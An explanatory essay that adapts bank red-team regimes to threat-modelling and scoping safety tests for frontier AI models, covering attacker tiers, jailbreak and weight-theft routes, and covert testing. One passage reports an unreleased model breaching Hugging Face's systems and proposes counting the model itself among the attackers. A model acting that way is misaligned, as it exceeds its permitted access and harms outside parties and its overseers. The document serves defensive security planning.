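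A more uncomfortable objection is that the tested firm pays the testers and proposes what they should attack. Testers who want more work have a reason not to embarrass their client, and a bank that knows one of its systems is weak has a reason to leave it out. Officials check the scope and the later stages of the test, and CREST accredits the specialists. The Bank of England also strongly encourages firms to change providers between tests and promises extra scrutiny of those that don't. But its stated reasons are to vary the methods and reduce reliance on a single provider, and the tested firm still pays the new provider. The 469 successes suggest that testers don't generally go easy on their clients, but they can't show what the testers agreed to leave alone.

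It is harder to establish whether the tests prevent real breaches. Regulators call CBEST "highly effective", but their annual reports mainly support the narrower claim that it finds serious faults which firms can then repair. Comparing breaches at tested and untested firms would not easily settle the question, because regulators select the most important firms for testing, and those firms probably attract more attackers. Tested firms could therefore suffer more breaches even if every test helped them.

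Comparing incident counts over time has a similar problem. Shepherd (2026), in *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience*, reports that firms notified the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) of more cyber incidents in October 2026 than in any other month of the previous year and a half. That could reflect weaker defences, more attacks or both. Repeated tests of the same firm would be more informative, especially if supervisors published whether old faults had returned and whether the firm had become quicker at catching the testers. Until such evidence exists, AI companies that copy the bank regimes have a good argument and a long list of discovered faults to rely on, but no demonstrated fall in breaches.

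### What British regulators said about AI in 2026

Bank supervisors have had to reconsider what attackers can do. In May 2026, the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury said in a joint statement that the most advanced AI models could already do more in cyber work than a skilled practitioner, faster and at lower cost. They expected firms that had neglected basic cyber security to become more exposed. *When machines attack* (Yong, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements paper, similarly concludes that these models reduce the expertise, time and resources needed for a sophisticated attack.

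When the FCA spoke to firms about their use of AI, several reported that models could combine minor flaws into a new route of attack. This ability used to help distinguish capable attackers from ordinary ones. If software has it, a bank that sorts simulated attackers by skill should no longer reserve its harder scenarios for states and the best criminal groups.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) cautions that AISI's cyber tests had no active defenders, so they did not show that models could attack well-defended targets reliably and without detection. The same caveat applies to AISI's later Zero Energy test. A bank test with an unsuspecting blue team could help fill this gap if the testers used the same models a criminal might.

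The Bank of England said in July that it was working to include AI scenarios in several forms of cyber and operational testing. UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade body, named CBEST and STAR-FS among them. In the November edition of its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank judged that AI agents and openly available models had become more sophisticated. It will include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 operational resilience stress test, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), and is preparing an exercise on how authorities would coordinate during simultaneous incidents. These plans address what happens when a shared supplier fails and several banks are in trouble at once, which an attack on a single bank cannot test well.

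The regulators have mostly avoided new rules. Their draft cyber guidance of November clarifies existing requirements, and the AI practices they published separately are non-binding. Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026) reports that the regulators believe AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and an attack that uses it. If they are right, Hunt's complaint about snapshots will become stronger each year.

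### The misuser is often a customer

A bank's red team usually has to break in, whereas much misuse of AI involves only opening an account, paying and typing a request. The company must distinguish that request from a similar one by a student or a security researcher. In July the Bank of England listed ways malicious actors might gain access to advanced models, and several, such as getting around safeguards or exploiting weak checks on customers, don't require entry to the company's network.

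In a bank test, the nearest equivalent to a customer who misuses an AI model is the malicious insider, who also starts with legitimate access. But a bank knows who its employees are and can dismiss them, while an AI company may know little about a customer, who can return under another name after losing an account.

How far an intruder gets through a network is therefore a poor measure of this kind of misuse, but testing the defenders without warning is still a good idea. Red-teamers could open ordinary accounts without telling the staff who look for misuse, and the company could record how much forbidden help they obtained before anyone stopped them. FAR.AI's cost estimates leave out the chance of being stopped.

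### Some harms have no past cases

Investigators can describe how Scattered Spider works because it has attacked real organisations. Nobody has caused a pandemic with the help of an AI model, so red teams have no attacker whose methods they could copy. The difference is smaller for hacking, where AI companies and governments have actual cases of misuse to study. For the rarest and worst harms, testers have to reason from what an attacker would want and need.

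Bank practice still helps here, because a CBEST scenario doesn't have to repeat a past attack. Specialists must consider it plausible and severe for the firm. The Financial Policy Committee reasoned in the same way in July when it set out three possible futures for AI and cyber risk, which depended on how much further the models improve, how quickly malicious actors get hold of them and how fast firms adapt. An AI company can state its assumptions about an unprecedented attack just as openly, and outsiders can dispute them. But the company can't compare its simulation with a real attack of that kind, so its conclusions deserve less confidence than a bank's.

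### Nobody can recall stolen weights

Much of what regulators ask of banks concerns recovery. A bank can cancel stolen passwords, rebuild its computers and restore its records. If someone steals an AI model's weights, the company can repair its network, but the thief keeps a working copy and can try to remove its safeguards. Banks can't retrieve stolen customer data either, but that data doesn't help the thief attack other people in the way a capable model could.

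Speed of detection therefore matters even more than it does in a bank. If the firms that detected the CBEST testers but could not contain them had been AI companies, they would have lost their model weights. A security test should compare how long the defenders take to stop an intruder with how long the intruder needs to copy the model. Recovery cannot undo the loss, but practising it is still worthwhile because the company would have to warn governments and possible victims.

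The advantage gained by stealing a closed model may not last long. In July the Bank of England cited evidence from AISI that openly available models may be only four to eight months behind the most advanced closed ones. But the theft still matters if the model was kept closed to give defenders those months to prepare.

### Models change faster than banks

Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June 2026 and Mythos 5.2 in November. A nine-month CBEST test that began on the day of the first launch would have been little more than half finished by the second. The NCSC and its partner agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance said in June that AI's cyber capabilities were developing over months, not years. Banks change their systems too, but they rarely replace the main system being tested partway through a test.

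An AI company would be foolish to copy the whole bank timetable for every model, but it can separate the work that goes out of date quickly from the work that doesn't. A gang's motives, money and willingness to bribe employees won't change because a company has released a new model, so much of the intelligence about attackers can carry over from one test to the next. Results about safeguards and capabilities go out of date much sooner. Tests of the company's own network are more like bank tests, because the offices, staff and suppliers stay largely the same between releases, so a test lasting most of a year can still make sense.

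## Choosing the attackers a test stands for

Intelligence about attackers stays useful longer than results about any one model, so an AI company can take the time to gather it carefully. Banks have a detailed method for turning such intelligence into a profile of a particular attacker. Most of that method would work for AI, but it is harder to apply to attackers who have not struck yet.

### From evidence to a named attacker

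The European Commission estimates that the intelligence provider in a bank test spends about four weeks gathering information about the bank (target intelligence) and its possible attackers (threat intelligence). The provider then has to work out which groups the testers might imitate.

According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Targeted Threat Intelligence Report Guidance* (2025), the provider begins with broad categories, such as organised crime and states, and works out how each relates to the bank. It then ranks specific groups by their intent and capability to attack. For each group, it must show with evidence why that group would target these functions of this bank. It must also explain why it left other attackers out.

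In an invented example from the ECB, a group that works for a hostile state has long targeted Europe, and in June it disabled a payment processor in a neighbouring country for two weeks. The state then orders it to look for a way into other European payment institutions. With those facts, an analyst can justify choosing this group for a test of a payment system and predict that it would try to shut the system down. A criminal gang with the same skills would attack differently, because it would want to send itself money through the system.

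The Commission requires scenarios for the attackers with the "highest threat severity scores" but gives no formula for the score. One published method comes from CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions. *CERT-EU's cyber threat intelligence framework* (Fortuna, 2026) describes a score that combines how often and how recently an attacker has struck, whom it targeted and how severe the results were. An attacker is rated "critical", the top rating, only if it has caused at least one significant incident that directly affected EU bodies. That rule is sensible for deciding which of today's alerts to read first, but it leaves a gap when choosing whom to imitate, because an attacker who has done nothing yet can't reach the top rating, however dangerous it may be.

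The provider uses its ranking to draft a longlist, normally of at least six scenarios, each describing an attack from start to finish. The control team lead selects three or more, which must include one that interrupts a service, one that corrupts data and one that exposes confidential information. The ECB asks the provider to forecast what each group will try next rather than rely on past attacks alone.

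At most one of the selected scenarios may be designed without reference to an observed attacker. The ECB calls it scenario-X. It can use methods nobody has seen yet, as long as they follow from expected developments and suit the bank. If the bank hasn't chosen a scenario-X when the attack begins, the parties can still agree to turn one of the other scenarios into one.

The choice of scenarios can still favor convenient attackers, because one of the official criteria is whether the testers think they can carry out the scenario. This rules out scenarios that are impossible to run, but it can also exclude attackers who are difficult to imitate. The Bank of England partly guards against this by requiring every test to consider malicious insiders and attacks through suppliers. It also admits that some threats, such as physical attacks, may not fit into a test, and tells firms to examine them separately.

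The method also produces much the same scenarios each year. Regulation Tomorrow reports that the most common scenarios in the 2024 tests involved highly capable attackers, suppliers, deceived employees and malicious insiders, which is close to the list for 2025. Perhaps large banks face the same kinds of attackers. If so, AI companies might share one general study of attackers and spend their own money on the details specific to each company.

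### Realistic or merely possible

The ECB wants scenarios to focus on "what is realistic rather than theoretically possible", and the Bank of England also prefers probable ones. Part of the reason is that the Bank expects the evidence behind a scenario to support the business case for repairs, and a board is more willing to pay to stop an attack that has already happened to someone else.

This preference suits banks, which have many attackers and a long record of attacks. If no criminal has ever used a certain method, it is probably not worth much to criminals. The same inference is weak for rare catastrophes. If the chance of a catastrophic attack were 1% a year, the chance of ten years without one would be 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, so a decade without an attack is little evidence that the yearly risk is zero rather than 1%. Most of the past decade also passed before anyone had a model that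 could help attackers much.

Records of past attacks also miss the best attackers. RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for its 2024 report on protecting model weights. Many of those who worked in national security said the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. RAND concludes that anyone who counts only detected attacks will systematically underestimate the most advanced ones.

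When there is no evidence about a whole attack, it is better to look for evidence about its parts than to drop the demand for evidence. A company free to imagine any attacker can imagine one that its defences happen to stop. In the early 1990s the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained scientists, tried to make biological weapons and failed, so the motive and the resources have existed together at least once. A capability test can investigate whether a model would supply what such a group lacked.

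The limit of one scenario-X in bank tests also looks too strict for a model that may help with biological weapons. No biological weapons scenario has a precedent involving AI, so a company that applied the limit literally would fill the rest of its test with hackers and fraudsters because the evidence about them is better. It should probably allow itself two scenario-Xs and state which parts of each rest on observation and which on assumption.

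### RAND's five tiers

A threat model also needs a measure of an attacker's strength. RAND sorts attackers into five tiers of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by what they can put into a single operation.

| Tier | People | Time | Budget | Starting position | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks |
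| OC2 | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal tools, no access | Professional hackers working alone |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure but no access; an insider has access but far fewer resources | Leading criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and the help of a state | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
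| OC5 | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

Budgets rise tenfold from the amateur tier to the lone professional tier, and a hundredfold from there to the criminal group tier. Insiders share a tier with criminal groups because a company needs a similar investment to defend against either, although an insider may have no money and little technical skill.

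RAND designed the tiers for people who break into AI companies, so they are a poorer fit for people who misuse a model. They also combine several resources into one scale, whereas AI testers often have plenty of one and little of another. The AISI expert who spent seven hours on a model's safeguards had at least the skill of OC2 but less time than OC1. In its random search, FAR.AI spent several times an amateur's budget on attacks that nobody had designed for the target. The tiers also measure labour in people, but in AISI's hardest network test a model did the work at a median cost of $168. A threat model should therefore give the tier as a label and list skill, time, money and access separately.

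### Which attackers the companies have in mind

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company's safeguards should grow with the dangers of its models, and the 2025 versions gave an unusually clear list of attackers. Under the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic promised to make a model's weights highly secure against theft by non-state attackers and to check that its safeguards could withstand persistent attempts at misuse. The thieves it would guard against included criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies. It excluded states that target Anthropic in particular, and about ten non-state groups with resources similar to those states'.

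In May 2025, Anthropic extended its standard's exclusions to sophisticated insiders and to insiders under a state's control. Previously, the only insiders it excluded were those who were both highly sophisticated and compromised by a state. The revised standard covered most of RAND's OC3 attacker category, except its most dangerous insiders, and little of OC4 or OC5.

Anthropic left out the strongest attackers because it expected the model to add little to the harm they could already do. That is a good reason when it is true of the particular model, because a thief with nothing to gain from the theft is hardly worth simulating. But Anthropic now believes that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, so the 2025 argument would not justify the same exclusion for Mythos 5.

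Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains Anthropic's argument that the danger depends on what every leading developer does and that the company would fall behind if it alone slowed down. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has sections on industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap and risk reports. A risk report is better than a fixed standard for naming different attackers for different models, but readers have to compare successive reports to notice when an attacker is no longer included.

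Google DeepMind has tied its security goals to RAND's five security levels, each meant to stop the attacker tier with the same number. The September 2025 edition of its *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends the second level for models that could give serious help with hacking or biological weapons, and higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. The second level should stop most lone professionals, but RAND notes that it doesn't cover insiders, who RAND believes are among the biggest risks to a system at that level. Taken literally, the recommendation would protect a model with dangerous biological knowledge from a skilled individual but not from a criminal syndicate, a disgruntled researcher or a state. Google may well protect its models better than that in practice.

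OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* describes attackers mainly by what they already know. A model reaches the "high" threshold in biology if it gives meaningful help to novices with basic technical training who want to recreate a known threat. It reaches "critical" if it would let an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. These descriptions help testers decide whom to recruit for capability tests. They are less useful for safeguard tests, since a novice in biology may be a patient and experienced attacker of chatbots, or may know someone who is.

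OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company had found its upcoming Astra system might have reached the critical threshold for hacking, and that another of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. None of RAND's tiers describes the model behind that breach, which was neither an outsider nor a disloyal employee. A company that runs such models in its own network has some reason to include the model itself among the attackers it considers for a test.

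### What is known about real misuse

The best evidence about real attackers comes from hacking. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. In November 2025, it described a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude against about thirty targets and broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that the model had done 80–90% of the work. The two attackers belonged to different tiers of capability, but both misused a product that anyone could buy.

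Reports like these are valuable because they describe real attackers and their aims. But a company can report only on the customers it catches, so the reports leave out attackers who escape notice or run an open model on a private computer. RAND's warning about detected attacks applies here too.

Low-effort attacks have become common. The EU's cybersecurity agency estimated that over 80% of the phishing emails identified between September 2024 and February 2025 had used AI to some extent, according to Security Affairs' *Reading the ENISA Threat Landscape 2025 report*. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) acknowledges that malicious actors use AI to attack on a larger scale, and that AI lets less skilled people take part.

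The most recent assessments also make a strong case for simulating a persistent attacker of modest skill. In November 2026 the NCSC reported a marked rise in attacks with AI agents since September (CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). The attackers were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but the NCSC saw nothing new in their methods and thought that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of the attacks. On 5 December the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure in many countries, under way since at least October (Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...*, 2026). These assessments are weaker evidence about the best state groups, which have the means and the motive to stay out of such reports.

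There is no comparable collection of cases for biological weapons. Companies can see worrying questions, but they seldom learn what the people who asked them did next. Governments may know more and have good reasons not to publish it. As a result, there is little public information about the facts a threat model needs: how many people want such help from an AI model, how skilled they are and how long they persist.

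Some of this intelligence could reach the companies without becoming public. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on consultations with more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research, lists arrangements for governments to share classified threat intelligence with AI companies among its priorities. Companies can also pool their own intelligence. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* describes work with other developers, through an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, on who might misuse models and what currently limits each type of attacker. If a company relies on secret intelligence, outsiders can't check whether the chosen attacker fits it. A regulator or government institute with the right clearance would have to check for them, as supervisors do for banks.

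### The case for a cheap red team

This section has so far treated convenience as a fault, but one can reasonably argue that most real attackers also do whatever is quick and easy, so a red team that does the same may represent them fairly well.

*"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers should take more account of what an attack costs and what the attacker gains. Academic research on attacking machine-learning systems had concentrated on mathematically sophisticated methods, many of which require a gradient, a calculation of how each small change to an input would alter the system's output. The paper examined phishing pages that had got past a commercial detector and found that their makers had used simple tricks.

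Microsoft's red team came to a similar view after testing more than a hundred products. Its *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) advises testers that simple methods often work as well as or better than gradient-based ones. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), Sinha, Grimes and colleagues likewise expect attackers to take the easiest route. Testers who imitated hostile states in attacks on banks also kept getting in through weak passwords and missing updates.

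All this is good evidence against one kind of unrealistic test, in which a brilliant attacker uses a difficult method when an easy one would do. But a sample of typical attackers represents typical attempts, and a company should care more about damage. The expected damage from a type of attacker is:

expected damage a year = attempts a year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The figures in this example are invented.

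| Attacker | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Damage per success | Expected damage a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petty fraudsters | 100,000 | 1 in 100 | $1,000 | $1 million |
| Extortion gangs | 20 | 1 in 10 | $2 million | $4 million |
| A group that seeks mass casualties | 0.01 (one a century) | 1 in 100 | $100 billion | $10 million |

The fraudsters make more than 99.9% of the attempts but cause about 7% of the expected damage. A red team that imitated attackers in proportion to their numbers would spend nearly all its time on them. The evidence in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* comes largely from attacks like theirs, where each success does limited damage and attackers would be foolish to spend much to achieve it.

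The example also shows how sensitive such reasoning is to its estimates. If the third group's chance of success were 1 in 1,000, its expected damage would fall to $1 million, the same as the fraudsters'. Nobody knows the true chance to within a factor of ten. That uncertainty is a reason for the company to include both a common attacker and a rare, dangerous one in the same programme, so that the test is still useful if the estimate is wrong, and to publish its estimates as ranges.

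### Attackers who can go elsewhere

An attacker refused by a well-defended model can try another. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and no company can then refuse their requests or close their account. In October, Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that these models trail the best closed models at hacking by six to seven months. The NCSC found that some of the attackers behind the recent rise were already using cheap open models.

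If an open model can already do what an attacker wants, a rational attacker has little reason to spend weeks getting past a closed model's safeguards, and a company that blocks the request may only send the attacker to the open model. The attackers who matter most to a safeguard test want something that only the newest models can provide, and can't or won't wait half a year for an open model to match them. That might include an extortion gang competing with other gangs but not a patient state, although a state might steal the weights instead.

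The argument has limits because attackers are not always rational, and a familiar paid service is easier to use than a downloaded model, which may be why the attackers in Anthropic's reports used Claude. The estimate also covers only hacking. The gap could be larger or smaller in biology, so a company would have to measure it there before dropping an attacker for this reason.

### Who gets to define the attacker

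The organisation that pays for a defence has an interest in assuming a weak attacker. The American nuclear industry has had this problem for decades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines a "design basis threat", the attacking force, including its weapons and tactics, that a power plant's guards must be able to defeat. If the NRC assumes a stronger force, the plant's owner needs more guards and has higher costs.

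In *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined how the NRC had revised this threat after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It found that the staff who assessed the threat had also collected the industry's comments on their drafts, and that some later changes matched the industry's objections. The NRC's commissioners then left out some weapons that their own staff had thought attackers could plausibly use. The GAO did not show that industry pressure had caused the changes, but it concluded that the process had created the opportunity for such influence and the appearance of it. It recommended that a different office handle the industry's comments and that the commissioners adopt explicit criteria for their decisions.

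The commissioners faced a legitimate question about how much a private company should have to resist, since it can't reasonably be expected to defeat an army. But the answer shouldn't change the description of who might attack. An AI company should list who might attack and, separately, which of those attackers it can be expected to resist. Somebody else, probably a government, has to deal with the risk from the remaining attackers, and it can't prepare for them if the document leaves them out.

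AI companies have a sharper conflict of interest than nuclear plants because they usually write their own threat models. Anthropic excluded more insiders from its threat model eight days before it first applied the ASL-3 standard, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic published the change, and the timing doesn't prove that cost or urgency drove it. But no outside authority had to approve it, whereas a bank in the EU can't start a test until the authority has accepted its intelligence report. In Britain, the Bank of England requires outside specialists to tell the regulator if they suspect a firm has manipulated a test's scope to look better.

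Commercial interests can also favour testing against stronger attackers. The people Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked specifications for top-tier red teaming, with attackers of realistic strength, second for cost-effectiveness among all the proposals. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red teaming to AI developers. The proposal may be right, but a company that sells elaborate tests benefits if the attackers are assumed to be strong, and one that pays for defences benefits if they are assumed to be weak, so neither should make the final choice.

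### Picking attackers for one model

Sinha and colleagues cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming, none of which reported a pre-engagement stage, the point at which cyber red teams agree what a test is for. Published papers may leave out steps that testers take in practice. Still, a company that wants to take this step could adapt the bank method as follows:

1. List the serious harms that the model could make easier, compared with open models and other tools that attackers already have.
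2. Name at least six candidate attackers who might want to cause those harms or steal the model. Include an insider, an attacker who comes through a supplier and, if the model works as an agent inside the company, the model itself.
3. Record each candidate's motive, skill, time, money and access, with the nearest RAND tier. Mark every entry as observed, inferred from similar cases or assumed.
4. Remove candidates who would gain little from this model or could easily get the same help elsewhere, and write down the reason for each removal.
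5. Estimate the expected damage from the rest, as a range.
6. Choose the attacker with the best evidence of actual activity and the one with the highest plausible expected damage. If these are the same, two attackers may be enough once a scenario-X is added.
7. Ask somebody who neither pays for the defences nor sells the test to approve the choice, including the removals.

One example is a closed model that is well ahead of open ones at hacking and may give real help with biology. The best-documented attacker is an extortion gang at OC3, with several months, stolen or rented accounts and no interest in publicity. Anthropic's reports and the NCSC's assessment support most of that profile. The attacker with the highest plausible damage is a small, well-funded group with a trained biologist and a year to spend. Its motive and resources have a precedent in Aum Shinrikyo, but its use of AI is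 an assumption, so it takes the place of scenario-X.

The third choice is a state that wants to steal the model's weights. There is strong evidence that such a state has the skill, but evidence that it wants this particular model may be secret. Even if a company can't hire anyone who can play this attacker convincingly, it should keep the state in its threat model and note that no test has covered it.

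## Deciding what the red team may attack

A company can have its red team play a formidable attacker and still get an easy test by limiting what the team may attack. Suppose the team plays a foreign intelligence agency, but the rules only let it type questions into the company's chatbot. A real agency could also bribe an engineer, break into a supplier or wait a year for an opening. The test covers none of these, so it only measures what a skilled customer could do.

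A red team's scope can narrow to convenient targets without anyone intending it. Each limit usually has a sensible reason, such as that one system is fragile, another belongs to a different department, or a supplier would object to an attack on a third. The red team is left with the systems it could easily get permission to attack, which are probably also the ones the company knows and defends best.

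### How a bank sets the boundary

Under the ECB's framework, a bank records its critical functions in a scope document, with a reason for including each one. The European Commission wants banks to choose functions by their importance to the bank and to the financial sector, including symbolic and political as well as economic importance. For each function, the bank lists the computer systems behind it, the suppliers that support those systems and the countries where the bank uses them. The test also covers the people who run the systems and the procedures they follow, usually including those at suppliers.

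A flag is an objective that the testers must reach. For each flag, the document states whether it concerns confidentiality (reading a secret), integrity (altering a record) or availability (stopping a service). The testers may enter through any part of the bank's computer infrastructure and work their way towards the flag. They may use a system that isn't critical, such as a forgotten one for ordering canteen lunches, if it connects to the main network.

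The ECB suggests a maximum of about ten functions. A bank that leaves others out must explain why in the scope document, which the board approves and the authority validates. A manager who wants to keep a weak system out of the test must therefore give a written reason that an outside official will read. But the testers may not attack every function in scope, because their targets depend on the threat intelligence and the route they take. A long scope document can therefore make a test look broader than it was.

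### Starting from the harm

An AI company can keep most of this procedure, but it should start from harms rather than functions. A bank's payment system does damage when it stops or goes wrong, while an AI model can do damage when it works as designed, if the wrong person is using it.

In the earlier example of a closed model that is well ahead of open ones at hacking and may help with biology, the harms to consider are an extortion gang getting help with break-ins, a small group getting help with a biological weapon, and a state stealing the weights. For each harm, the company lists the routes the attacker could take to its goal and the people, procedures, software and suppliers along each route. It then sets a flag that the testers can reach without doing real damage.

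| Route | What it offers an attacker | A possible flag |
|---|---|---|
| Chat product | Cheap and familiar access to the model | Usable answers to most of a fixed set of forbidden requests |
| Developer interface | Access for the attacker's own software, perhaps with different filters | The same answers in large numbers before anyone intervenes |
| Fine-tuning (further training on a customer's data) | A chance to weaken the model's refusals | A customised model that answers what the original refuses |
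| Agent tools | A model that acts instead of only advising | A forbidden action completed against a practice target |
| Special access for vetted users | A version with fewer restrictions | Approval for an applicant who should fail the checks |
| Account creation and bans | A way back after each failure | A working account a week after a ban |
| Suppliers | A trusted connection, perhaps with weaker defences | Entry to an internal system through a supplier |
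| Staff | Passwords, approvals and inside knowledge | Use of an employee's login |
| The weights | A permanent copy without filters or monitoring | A copy of a dummy file that the company guards like the real weights |

A flag should be something the attacker would want. Making a model produce one rude or forbidden sentence is a poor flag, because no gang could do much with it. If the flag is a dummy file standing in for the model's weights, it should be as large as the real weights, so the defenders have a realistic amount of time to notice someone copying it.

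Attackers can also combine routes. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that members of an online forum had gained unauthorised access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. They reportedly used the login details of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The incident therefore involved a supplier, a member of its staff and special access. Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the supplier or affected its own systems. That may well be true, but outsiders had still reached a restricted model, so a test limited to Anthropic's own network would have missed the problem.

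### What a narrow test leaves out

Testing the model alone can make a company's defences look worse than they are, because it leaves out filters, account monitoring and bans. That may be why GPT-5.6 Sol did poorly in OpenAI's refusal tests but withstood FAR.AI's attacks. It can also make the defences look too strong, since attackers might fine-tune the model, use a version with fewer restrictions or trick someone into granting them access.

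A test of a single product has a similar weakness. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of the nine routes in the table has a 95% chance of holding against a particular attacker. If the routes are independent, the chance that all nine hold is 0.95⁹, or about 63%. A company that tested only the chat product would learn only that route's 95% figure. In practice the routes are not independent. Products that share a filter tend to hold or fail together, so the true figure would be higher than 63%.

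That suggests an efficient way to test many products. The red team can attack the shared defences thoroughly through one product, then look for differences in the others. Some differences are deliberate. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that automatically monitors for misuse by business customers whose data Anthropic does not retain. A red team with an ordinary account would learn little about how well that system works. AISI found that a defence's strength against one kind of request does not carry over to another.

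### The Cathedral intrusion

In October 2026, a security startup called Cathedral used AI agents to get into Anthropic's systems under Anthropic's programme for outside researchers, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026). Four former staff of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency had founded Cathedral a few months earlier. Cathedral said the agents took less than 12 hours to find a way in through other companies' software for tasks such as sales and administration, which a narrow scope could easily have left out. The agents reached salary and job-offer details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

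Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said customers' conversations, source code and model weights were untouched. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic cut off access the same day. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of breaking some of the programme's rules, not disclosing everything it had done and overstating the danger to national security. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to the absolute minimum, in line with good practice.

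According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the *Washington Post*'s reporting, the AI startup Cathedral said it broke into Anthropic's internal systems within 12 hours. Anthropic said Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Both accounts can be true if the 12 hours cover only the successful attempt. If Anthropic is right, a test limited to its own software would have been reassuring, even though the same attackers could get in by another route within half a day.

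The route was foreseeable. An Anthropic employee who had resigned publicly the month before had criticised the company's reliance on ordinary commercial software, 凤凰网 reports. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report at the newspaper's request. He thought the researchers had found a major problem that is difficult for every company but that Anthropic could have handled better.

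It is less clear how much the intrusion reveals about the safety of the weights. Both companies have a stake in the answer, because alarm helps Cathedral sell security tools and would hurt Anthropic. Cathedral didn't reach the weights, but this is weak evidence that a thief could not have. Under the May 2026 rules of Anthropic's public bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, researchers were to go no further than needed to prove a weakness and to avoid reading stored communications. A bank's red team in the same position would have carried on towards its flag. Salary details and staff messages could also help someone choose an employee to bribe or deceive, so a system can matter to the security of the weights without holding them.

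### Live systems and unsuspecting defenders

A test replica of Anthropic's network might not have included the sales software. Banks test live systems partly because a replica tends to lack the odd connections and shortcuts that build up around a real network. Testing can damage live systems, so the ECB expects a bank to check beforehand that it has backups and can restore them.

Keeping the test secret lets it measure whether the defenders notice the attack. Under EU rules, a bank can tell staff outside the control team about a test only for a compelling reason and with the test manager's prior agreement. In an AI company, the blue team would include the people who review suspicious conversations, close accounts and vet applicants for special access, as well as those who defend the network. An automatic filter works the same way whether or not anyone expects an attack, but the people who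 decide what to do about its warnings may act differently if they expect one.

In a covert test of misuse, the company would not protect the red team's accounts from bans. As in a bank's covert test, a few leaders of the enforcement team would know about the test and could stop a false alarm from going further. They would also have to halt the test if it took so much of the reviewers' time that they might miss real attackers.

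Public bug bounties usually can't measure how defenders would respond to a real attack. Anthropic's May 2026 rules required researchers to open accounts with a recognisable email address and label their requests with their user name. The labels help the company investigate reports, but a defender who sees one has little reason to react as if a criminal had broken in.

Timing matters too, because a test before release includes no ordinary customers. Suppose that after launch a filter flags 10,000 conversations a day and staff read 1,000 of them at random, so each has a 10% chance of being read. A misuser who sets off the filter in five conversations that day then has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of having at least one read. Before launch, the testers' conversations may be the only ones flagged, so staff could read them all. Real reviewers would start with the most alarming cases, so a careful attacker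 would be more likely to escape notice than in this example, and a blatant one less likely.

A test before release also can't show how quickly banned customers return or whether users will share successful methods with one another. Testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before its launch, but they could not have answered those questions, however skilled they were. Waiting until after launch is uncomfortable if the possible harm is severe, but the company could instead run a covert test on the model it already sells, since the same staff and account systems will probably protect the next one.

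### Which exclusions are defensible

Real attackers don't follow a scope document, so every exclusion makes a test less realistic, but some are still worth having. Besides the ban on bribes and threats, bank testers may not destroy equipment without permission or deliberately interrupt a critical function, and AI companies have no reason to be more permissive. The ECB does allow for deceptive emails, phone calls and in-person visits, if the bank has checked that they are legal.

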